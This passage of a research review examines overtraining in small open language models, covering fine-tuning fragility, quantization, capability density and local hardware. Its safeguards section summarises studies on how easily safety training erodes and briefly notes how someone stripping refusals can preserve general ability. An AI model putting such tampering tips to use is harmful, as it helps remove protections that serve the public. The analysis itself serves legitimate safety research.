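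The team concluded that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives catastrophic overtraining, but acknowledged that their evidence is only a correlation. Their measure of sharpness is also close to Springer's noise test, since it records how much a model's predictions change when noise is added to the weights. The new finding is that SmolLM3's sensitivity changed little over trillions of tokens, then increased within a short final phase.

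### Changes to training that reduce the damage

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, leaving it out should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1B and 8B models with and without it. Without decay, the 8B model's loss after pretraining was 0.127 higher than the best result with decay, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average across tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. The gain for the 1B model was only 0.3 points. The advantage also appeared in models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

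Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation to try to avoid narrow valleys directly. At each step, the software shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights. They compared this with ordinary training in models of 20 to 150 million parameters, using over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Their main example was a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on code raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.5 after standard training and by 0.1 after sharpness-aware training, though both versions learned the code equally well. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text.

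The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but using it only while the learning rate falls gives much of the benefit for about 10% more compute overall. The team tested this by training OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens after its original 4 trillion. Compared with the standard recipe, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning was 31% smaller for one mathematics dataset, 22% smaller for another and 35% smaller for general instructions, but no smaller for a music dataset. In the small models, a higher pretraining learning rate and a shorter decay phase also helped. The fine-tuned model did best with a decay phase of 5% of the run, the shortest tested, while a 20% decay phase gave the lowest pretraining loss.

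A simpler option is weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied this setting in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their most overtrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 140 tokens per parameter, had its lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, at the usual setting of 0.1. Raising the setting to 0.3 increased the loss to 2.621 but gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. This shows that a model with a higher pretraining loss can be easier to adapt. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic overtraining, because 140 tokens per parameter is far below the level at which OLMo-1B declined.

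The harm from overtraining also depends on the fine-tuning method. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with the same checkpoints but moved gradually from pretraining data to fine-tuning data instead of switching at once. This reduced the harm. The method requires access to the pretraining data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private.

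### Quantization

Quantization also alters the weights, because it rounds each one. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the effect on models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They compressed the finished models with GPTQ, a common method that chooses the rounding so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. The loss rose more in models that had seen more text, and less in larger models. Their formula for the rise is

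δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

Here P is the number of bits per weight, and C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. The values of a and b are similar, so for a given number of bits the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. The damage also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls.

Adding δ to the Chinchilla formula gives another U-shaped curve. More text lowers the term B/Dᵝ but raises δ, and beyond some point the compressed model gets worse with further training. Setting the slope to zero puts that point at

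D^(a+β) = (βB / aC) × N^b × e^(P/c)

The point at which more training text starts to make the compressed model worse comes later for larger models and at higher precision. In the experiments, the smallest models reached that point at the lowest precision. In the other cases, more text still helped the compressed model, but less than it helped the original.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It extrapolated the trend to models trained on 100 trillion tokens and predicted that low-bit quantization would seriously damage them, particularly a 7B model.

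Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, disputed both results. They compressed hundreds of checkpoints from six open model projects, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

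They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, producing six versions by lowering the learning rate at different points. Quantization damaged all six to a similar degree. When they repeated Kumar's experiment with its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, the damage again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant learning rate followed by a short decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

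Later training stages also changed how easily SmolLM3 could be compressed. Training on longer texts made compression easier, a stage focused on reasoning made it much harder, and fine-tuning then partly reversed the reasoning stage's effect. The released model is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and 3-bit quantization degraded it less than it degraded either checkpoint.

Pretraining can make a model more robust to rounding. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* that rounding errors build up quickly in a network with random weights but partly cancel out in a trained one, and that this cancellation develops during pretraining. The finding explains why quantization works as well as it does, but it doesn't show whether the benefit continues to grow in heavily overtrained models.

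These findings matter for home use, where a model may fit in memory only after quantization. An overtrained model is less useful there if quantization degrades it more. Watts and colleagues found that in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 400 tokens per parameter, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14 after standard training and by 0.08 after sharpness-aware training. Huang and colleagues had to train their small model on four times as much text to lower its loss by 0.14, so an increase of that size can cancel the benefit of a large amount of extra training.

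Developers can reduce the problem by changing the final phase of training or by training with rounded weights from the start. People who download finished weights usually can't afford to do either. Scores for the 16-bit version may therefore overstate how well their 4-bit copies perform, and 3-bit copies may fall even further short.

### A law of overtraining or a product of training settings?

The table compares the experiments that bear most directly on this question.

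| Experiment | Model size | Highest tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Effect of more training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, noise and fine-tuning | 30M | about 4,300 | Falls gradually to zero | More damage |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B | 1B | about 3,000 | Falls during a single run | Worse after fine-tuning beyond 2.5T tokens |
| Kumar and colleagues, quantization | 30M | about 870 | Falls gradually | More damage |
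| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, quantization | 160M | about 625 | Constant, then falls | Similar damage at all lengths |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, SmolLM3 quantization | 3B | about 3,700 | Constant, then falls | Roughly level until the learning rate falls |
| Watts and colleagues, quantization | 60M | about 3,200 | Constant, then falls over the last 10% | More damage |

Learning-rate decay explains much of the pattern but probably not all of it. Springer's controlled models all ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were still more fragile. One possible reason is that a gradual decay schedule gets longer with the run, so longer runs also spend more steps at a low learning rate, which would fit the finding that shorter decay phases help. But the Watts runs in the last row had a constant rate for most of training, and their damage still grew with the amount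 of text. Those runs reached about five times as many tokens per parameter as the 160-million-parameter runs that showed no such growth, so the amount of text may matter only when the ratio of tokens to parameters is high.

Standard training methods probably tend to make small models more fragile as they are trained on more text, and developers can probably weaken this tendency considerably. Because fragility also depends on the training method, it can't be predicted from parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) alone, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts loss from only those two numbers. With sharpness-aware training, the 60-million-parameter models' results after fine-tuning kept improving at base losses where those of the standard models had begun to get worse. The evidence is thin for the models people download, since most controlled runs used fewer than 200 million parameters,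 and no experiment here tested a dense model near the 12,600 tokens per parameter of LFM2.5-2.6B.

### What this could mean for safeguards

Greater sensitivity could affect safeguards in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example to improve a model's mathematics, might accidentally erode safety training more easily. Deliberately changing the weights enough to stop refusals might also do more damage to the model's other abilities. Both effects are inferences, since no known experiment has given models with different amounts of pretraining the same safety training, altered them in the same way, and then measured both refusals and general ability.

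The closest experiment is in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which took checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. In checkpoints with more pretraining, safety scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. This suggests that overtraining could make safety training easier to reverse, but the experiment used harmful data, so it doesn't show whether safety training also becomes easier to undo by accident. It also varied only the amount of text within one family of checkpoints, so the learning-rate problem may apply here too. In a separate test on Qwen models, scores also fell faster at first in larger models, so a small model's size might offset some of any fragility that overtraining adds.

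Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally erode a model's safety behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems nearly quadrupled the rate at which harmful requests succeeded against models with standard pretraining, but barely changed it for models that had received safety training during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that models kept the behaviour they had after safety training through another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning.

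The timing and content of pretraining text can affect how well a model's refusals survive later training, even when the amount of text stays the same. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained a 1.7B model on 600 billion tokens and found that refusals often survived harmless fine-tuning best when safety material was introduced 20 to 60% of the way through the run. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the final 500 million tokens of a 1B model's pretraining, using either web text or safety material. After identical later training, the version with safety material lost less of its tendency to refuse. A developer's choice of text could therefore outweigh any effect overtraining has on the accidental loss of refusals.

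The first inference is also uncertain because Springer's experiments measured the loss of abilities learned in pretraining, whereas most developers add refusals afterwards. Refusals and pretrained abilities may not be equally fragile.

The second inference, that tampering would reduce capability more, offers little protection even if it is correct. Someone removing safeguards can choose a low learning rate, which preserved more general ability in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, or mix in ordinary text to lessen the change. The loss in OLMo-1B was only 2 to 3%, which is unlikely to deter anyone who wants a model that answers harmful requests.

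## Benchmark records and knowledge tests: how much fits in a small model

Benchmark scores of released models show the combined effect of differences in size, training text, design and later training, whereas controlled experiments vary only one or two things at a time. Small models now match much larger ones released a year or two earlier on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, but models of a given size have barely improved on tests of obscure facts since 2023.

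### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much ability a model has for its size, which they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 4B model scores as well as an 8B reference model, its effective parameter count is 8B and its density is 2.

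To use this measure, the team had to predict the score of a reference model of any size. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula like Hoffmann's to the models' loss. They measured this loss only on the answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. Models this small mostly score close to chance on hard benchmarks, so the team used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 series to fit an S-shaped curve linking loss to score. Working backwards, they could convert a score into a loss and then into a model size. Loss also depends on the amount of training text, so they fixed that amount at 1 trillion tokens for every reference model.

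They applied the method to 29 open base models released since Llama 1 in February 2023. The five benchmarks were MMLU, a set of hard reasoning problems, a set of competition mathematics problems and two programming tests. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A line through the record holders gives

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where t is the time in days and A is about 0.007, so the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months. This is the densing law.

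If the best 8B model available one January performs like a 24B reference model, its density is 3. About 3.3 months later the best density should be 6, so a 4B model would perform as well, and the memory needed for 16-bit weights would fall from 16 GB to 8 GB. By the following January, a little over 600 million parameters should be enough. Two real models fit the early part of this pattern. About four months after Mistral-7B's release, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat it with roughly 35% of the parameters, compared with the 41% or so that the law predicts for that interval.

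*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University, 2025) reports an updated version with 51 models released up to April 2025, which found a doubling time of 3.5 months.

### Objections to the densing law

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Four of their five tests measure reasoning or programming, and only MMLU depends heavily on knowledge. The trend also follows the record holders, so it doesn't describe a typical model. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time but did not have the highest density.

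Contamination, where test questions end up in the training text, is a bigger problem because it can increase over time and look like progress. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) found that 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on leaked test data beat 65-billion-parameter models on most tasks. Practice with similar questions can also raise scores, so a higher score may reflect familiarity with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to correct for this. Xiao's team excluded fine-tuned models for this reason, but many developers mix fine-tuning data into pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models can reproduce entire benchmark questions and reference answers that do not appear in their input.

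*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reduces the risk of contamination by testing how well base models predict newly published text, although that text may still contain material the models have seen before.

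None of the reference models trained for the loss formula had as many as 1 billion parameters, so the effective size of a larger model is an extrapolation. The team trained them on the data used for MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the record holders, and also helped develop the MiniCPM series. Using different reference models would change the doubling time if their scores rose faster or more slowly with size, but not if the switch only multiplied every density by the same number.

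### A test of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests whether the densing law holds for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Its 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal, while harder ones ask when National Pingtung University of Education was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

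After removing 89 faulty questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the fitted line, an 8B model scores about 39%, a 70B model 54% and a 1-trillion-parameter model 72%.

Li then added the release date, using 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026:

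score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

The fit without dates gave β₁ = 0.149, so doubling the number of parameters raises the score by about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months for this kind of knowledge, the score would rise by about 0.0129 a month at a fixed size. The measured rise was 0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. New 8B models would reach the level of today's 70B models in 11 months at the predicted rate, nine years at the measured rate, and about three and a half years at the top of the confidence interval.

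Li also estimated the monthly change on four standard benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

| Test | Main content | Models compared | Monthly change at a fixed size, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions that need more reasoning than MMLU | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 |
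| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |

The way Li selected questions may exaggerate the importance of model size. Li used a series of increasingly capable models to select them, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. SimpleQA, which Li did not design, also shows almost no improvement over time, but only ten models had published scores.

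Newer models may also score lower because they refuse to answer more often when unsure, and Li counts a refusal as not knowing. But an earlier version of the study, which subtracted points for wrong answers and so favoured cautious models, also found a flat trend over time.

Sturgeon and Chan (2026) checked that earlier version in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although Li had written that it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, called the original work an "early-stage study" and later revised it.

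The trend stayed flat in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks, including those with separate baselines for each developer and each model family. They conclude that open models of a given size have not become better at recalling rare facts. They do not think this refutes the densing law in general, because Xiao's team did not design it to cover that kind of recall. The result is fairly solid for open models of known size, but the estimates for closed models remain unreliable.

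### Why skills compress better than facts

Li explains these results by dividing a model's parameters among skills, language and facts. A skill is a general method, so a model that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen. Better training may let a smaller model learn the same method. But nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure university from other knowledge. If each of 500 possible years is equally likely, storing the right one takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), however good the training is.

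In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how many bits fit in a model by training models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on artificial biographies. After showing the models each piece of knowledge 1,000 times, they found a peak capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues, whom Li cites, used another method and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, so Li gives a range of 2 to 4 bits.

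At those rates, an 8B model could hold 2 to 4 GB of facts, and LFM2.5-350M could hold only about 90 to 175 MB, even though it was trained on 28 trillion tokens. Real models probably store less, because most obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in training text. Overtraining could help by repeating those facts more often, but only until the model reaches its capacity. The flat trend suggests that overtraining has not helped much so far, since developers greatly increased tokens per parameter over the same period.

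Quantization imposes a stricter limit, because a file can't hold more information than its size allows. The 3.9 GB version of the 27-billion-parameter Bonsai model has room for about 31 billion bits. At 2 bits of facts per parameter, the uncompressed model could hold 54 billion bits. If it held more than about 31 billion, compression must have removed some of them.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) supports the distinction between skills and facts with controlled training runs. At a fixed training budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best model size was larger for knowledge questions than for code, even when the relevant material made up the same share of the training text. A developer who trains a smaller model for longer therefore probably loses more knowledge than programming ability.

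These limits apply to the total number of facts, but a developer can choose which facts to include. A 1,000-page handbook with 3,000 characters a page contains 24 million bits at 8 bits a character. That is less than 0.5% of what LFM2.5-2.6B could hold at 2 bits per parameter. A small model could therefore learn one specialised subject well if its training text covered that subject often enough.

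In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered text did worse on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions indicated that they lacked the knowledge, not just familiarity with the test format.

### How far search can fill the gap

A model does not have to store a fact that it can look up. A search tool finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model reads and combines them. This requires reasoning, at which small models have been improving quickly. Storage is rarely a problem, since an ordinary laptop's disk holds far more than the few gigabytes of facts that could fit in an 8B model.

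Mallen and colleagues (2023), whom Li cites, found that looking up documents worked for less popular facts that the models failed to recall. Longer reasoning was a poor substitute in Li's tests. Across 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, it raised scores by an average of only 2.3 percentage points and gave no benefit on the hardest questions.

Search only works if someone has written the fact down where the tool can find it. The model also has to detect when it needs help, which some small models do badly. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer Li's hardest questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of responding with "I don't know." Long documents also need a large key-value cache, which reduces a small model's memory advantage.

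Search can probably supply many isolated facts, such as dates, names and specifications. It is less clear how well search can replace the broad background knowledge that helps a user or a model decide what to search for and which of two conflicting documents to believe. Li's results can't settle this, because the questions were about single facts and the tests measured what models could recall without help.

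### The "condensing law" of security information

Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that medium-sized models are best at security tasks. The paper is about recognising attacks, such as a malicious command hidden in a web request. Despite its title, it does not measure how many facts about software flaws or attack methods a model can store.

Their argument is that a very small model understands too little to recognise an attack, while a large model is so good at filling in what an input was meant to say that it mentally corrects the suspicious part. They express this as

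U(N) = K(N) × R(N)

K is the model's knowledge of normal data, which grows with size. R is the share of security-relevant information that survives inside the model, which is expected to shrink as the model grows. Their product, U, is the usable security information, which would then be highest at some medium size.

The theory depends on strong assumptions. The team chose the product formula without deriving it, and their proof that R shrinks assumes that later layers receive only the corrected version of the input. A large model might instead keep both the original and corrected versions.

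The experiments are also limited. In the Pythia family of models, the internal representations of normal and malicious web requests were closer together in larger models. But the team compared the same two layers in every model, and these come relatively earlier in larger models, which usually have more layers. A smaller average distance also does not prove that a model has lost the information that distinguishes the two kinds of request. In a second test, with 1,000 examples from code, network traffic, system logs and AI agents, medium-sized models scored highest, but the test included only 12 models, which differed in much more than size.

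If the result holds up, small models could be useful for detecting attacks. The result is not evidence that small models know as much about security as large ones, and the results on obscure facts suggest that they know less.

### What drives the improvement

Improved architecture and reinforcement learning could also explain why small models score better than they used to, besides overtraining, better data and distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

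Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better pretraining data. Tsinghua University's account of the later version credits architecture, training algorithms and data processing. Neither source quantifies how much each cause contributed. Xiao's team measured only base models, so reinforcement learning after pretraining can't explain the original trend, though it may have added gains since.

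Training after the main run improves some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best fine-tuned models built with similar amounts of pretraining compute. The base models scored close to the fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on competition mathematics and instruction following. Zhang's team did not separate reinforcement learning from other methods, so the comparison shows only their combined effect.

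### Distillation

Distillation does not always make a model better for its size. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and then using distillation to restore performance. Xiao and colleagues found that both had a lower density than the 8B model. Of the compressed models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its larger counterpart. They suggest that the others were trained too little after compression.

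*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) offers the most careful comparison for one form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's written reasoning. The researchers had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer the same questions twice, once directly and once with its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows average scores after training on general material.

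| Model size | Open-ended mathematics, direct answers | Open-ended mathematics, with reasoning | General multiple choice, direct answers | General multiple choice, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

For models of the same size, training on reasoning examples usually helped, and on open-ended mathematics the 3B model trained on reasoning beat the 14B model trained without it. But the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them took much more compute. With the same training compute, a larger model trained on direct answers usually did at least as well. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7B model trained on direct answers needed a fifth of the compute to match a 3B model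 trained on reasoning. The disadvantage of reasoning shrank as models grew, and from 7B upwards it was competitive on open-ended tasks.

For someone whose laptop can't hold a 14B model, the comparison at a fixed size matters most, and slower answers may be acceptable if the model fits. The experiment does not show how much distillation adds overall, because both groups of models learned from the same teacher.

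Distillation has also become politically contentious. Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. These are opinions, not measurements of how much distillation contributed.

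Li looked for signs of distillation by checking how often two models gave the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Models from unrelated developers almost never did. But ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max in 36 to 50% of the cases where both models were wrong. Li considers this consistent with training on a mixture of other models' outputs. Shared training data could also produce matching errors, and Sturgeon and Chan warn that differences in answering style can distort comparisons between developers. Even strong evidence of distillation would not show how much distillation improved the model.

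### How much comes from overtraining

No published study appears to isolate how much of the improvement comes from overtraining. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists separating capability gains by stage of a model's life as future work. Sturgeon and Chan ask whether the densing law might simply reflect more compute spent on small models.

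Since the effective size assumes 1 trillion training tokens, a model trained on more text gets a higher density even if nothing else about it is better. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23B model trained on 1 trillion. As a rough estimate, overtraining alone would therefore give the 8B model a density of 2.9, and unlimited text would raise this only to about 7.

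Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, even though it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the amount assumed for the reference models. The low figure must therefore have causes other than too little text, such as weaker data, a less efficient design or less exposure to benchmark questions. The highest density then rose at least thirtyfold by 2024. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.9 is about a third of that rise. This estimate is crude because it applies a formula for loss on ordinary text to benchmark scores.

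Comparing models with equal training compute suggests that training on more text played a larger role. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Between mid-2022 and March 2025, these scores changed little on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but kept rising on competition mathematics. In Li's data, GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores rose quickly at a fixed model size. If both results are right, much of the progress on those two tests came from using more compute to train models of the same size, largely by training them on more text. But the two studies used different models and periods, and partly different versions of the tests.

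Other evidence favours better data and methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's Llama models to estimate how quickly developers have learned to get more ability from the same training compute. The estimates, which exclude distilled models, ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold a year depending on the Llama generation, with uncertainty intervals running from 1 to 50. Overtraining can't produce this kind of gain, because it uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given loss. Overtraining is probably an important cause of the progress in small models, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of that progress.

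## Hardware and release data: who can run capable open models

Improvements in small models matter most to people whose hardware can't hold a large one. A device's memory capacity determines which models it can run, and its memory speed largely determines how long the user waits for an answer.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, an 8B model takes 16 GB and a 60B model takes 120 GB. At 4 bits (half a byte), they take 4 GB and 30 GB. Real 4-bit files average about 0.54 bytes per parameter, according to Epoch AI, so these files are closer to 4.3 GB and 32.4 GB.

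The device also needs memory for the key-value cache and the software. In an August 2025 study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI allowed about 9 GB for both, assuming a text of 8,000 tokens. This leaves room for a model with about 27 billion parameters on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, or about 40 billion on a card with 32 GB, so the 60B model fits on neither.

Epoch estimated that the cache would grow to about 16 GB for the 20,000 tokens that some reasoning models write. By the same arithmetic, the limits would fall to about 11 billion and 25 billion parameters.

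Newer designs need much less cache than this. In Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that Meta released in August 2026, three of every four layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens. The dimensions in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, imply a cache of about 1.8 GB for a 131,000-token text. The smaller 4-bit version takes 16.8 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB GPU even though the model exceeds Epoch's limit.

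Overtraining can reduce the memory needed to run a model of a given capability. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 34B model trained on far fewer tokens. At 4 bits per weight, the 34B model takes about 18 GB of memory and needs a good gaming card or a well-equipped laptop, while the 8B model runs on an ordinary laptop.

### What sets the speed

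When one person uses a model, the device has to read all the active weights from memory for every token it generates. This sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, used this calculation to compare models, assuming a bandwidth of 614 GB per second and 16-bit weights. A dense 30B model reads 60 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 10 tokens per second. With 4-bit weights, the limit is about 38 tokens per second.

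A mixture-of-experts model can be large and still fast. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters in total and 3.4 billion active. It runs its middle layers three times for each token, so it reads as many weights per token as a model with 5.4 billion active parameters. Under the same assumptions, its limit is about 57 tokens per second, more than five times that of a dense 30B model, though it needs nearly as much memory.

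Actual speeds are lower than these limits. Meta measured 74.9 tokens per second for the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and 26.6 on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip. The two tests used different software, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference.

Meta also supplies a small "drafter" model that proposes blocks of 16 tokens. The main model checks each block in one pass and corrects any errors, so a single read of the weights can produce several tokens. The drafter raised the speeds to 233.4 and 50.2 tokens per second and used another 1.6 GB of memory.

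### From a phone to a server

The table lists models that each type of hardware can hold. The 4-bit sizes for MiniCPM5 and Kimi K2 are estimates that assume 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Hardware | Example model | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B at 4 bits | about 8 GB |
| Laptop with 32 GB of memory | Inkling 2 Mini, mostly at 4 bits | about 20 GB |
| Gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | Muse Glimmer 30B at 4 bits | 17 or 20 GB |
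| One data-centre chip with 80 GB | Muse Glimmer 30B at 16 bits | 59 GB |
| Server with eight such chips | Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) at 4 bits | about 540 GB |

On an iPhone 18 Pro Max, the model generates about 52 tokens per second, or 30 if it may use only about 3 GB of memory, according to OpenBMB figures cited in WATTBA. Three gigabytes is less than 2 bits per parameter, so the weights must either be compressed much further or stay partly in storage. Long tasks are slow even at the higher speed. The model writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task on a broad set of tests, according to a December 2026 article by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. At 52 tokens per second, an average task would take about 27 minutes.

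An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, though the price may have changed and the buyer also needs a computer. Renting is often cheaper. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on other companies' servers, lists Muse Glimmer at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. For $2,500, a user could buy about 2.1 billion output tokens. At the speeds Meta measured, the card would need over ten months of continuous use to generate that many, or about three and a half months with the drafter. This comparison leaves out electricity and the cost of input tokens, which can be large for agents that read many documents.

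Few individuals would therefore save money by buying a card just to run a model like this. People may still want one for privacy or offline use, or so that no provider can monitor them or close their account.

### How far consumer hardware is behind

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a leading Nvidia gaming card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to the record scores in each group and measured the average time between the lines.

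| Measure | Content | Average lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions that require reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75% in December 2024.

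The similar results on three of the measures are weaker confirmation than three independent results would be, because the Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this warning, although votes reflect users' tastes as well as a model's ability. The small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

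Epoch AI attributes the short lag to distillation, better gaming cards and open developers scaling up about as fast as closed ones. It does not list overtraining as a separate cause, but its *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

That page listed no update of the consumer-card estimate by the end of October 2026, but other data allow two rough checks. Both use models small enough for a 32 GB card at 4 bits:

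- Google's Gemma 4 31B came out in April 2026 and scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to Meta's comparison. The best closed models passed that level between June and July 2025, nine to ten months earlier.
- Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35B mixture-of-experts model, came out in February 2026. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3, had come out ten months earlier.

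Both results fall within Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months, so they give no sign that the lag had shrunk by early 2026. But two models are too few to establish an average, and the uncertainty range for the Qwen score runs from 141.0 to 151.4.

### How far open models of any size are behind

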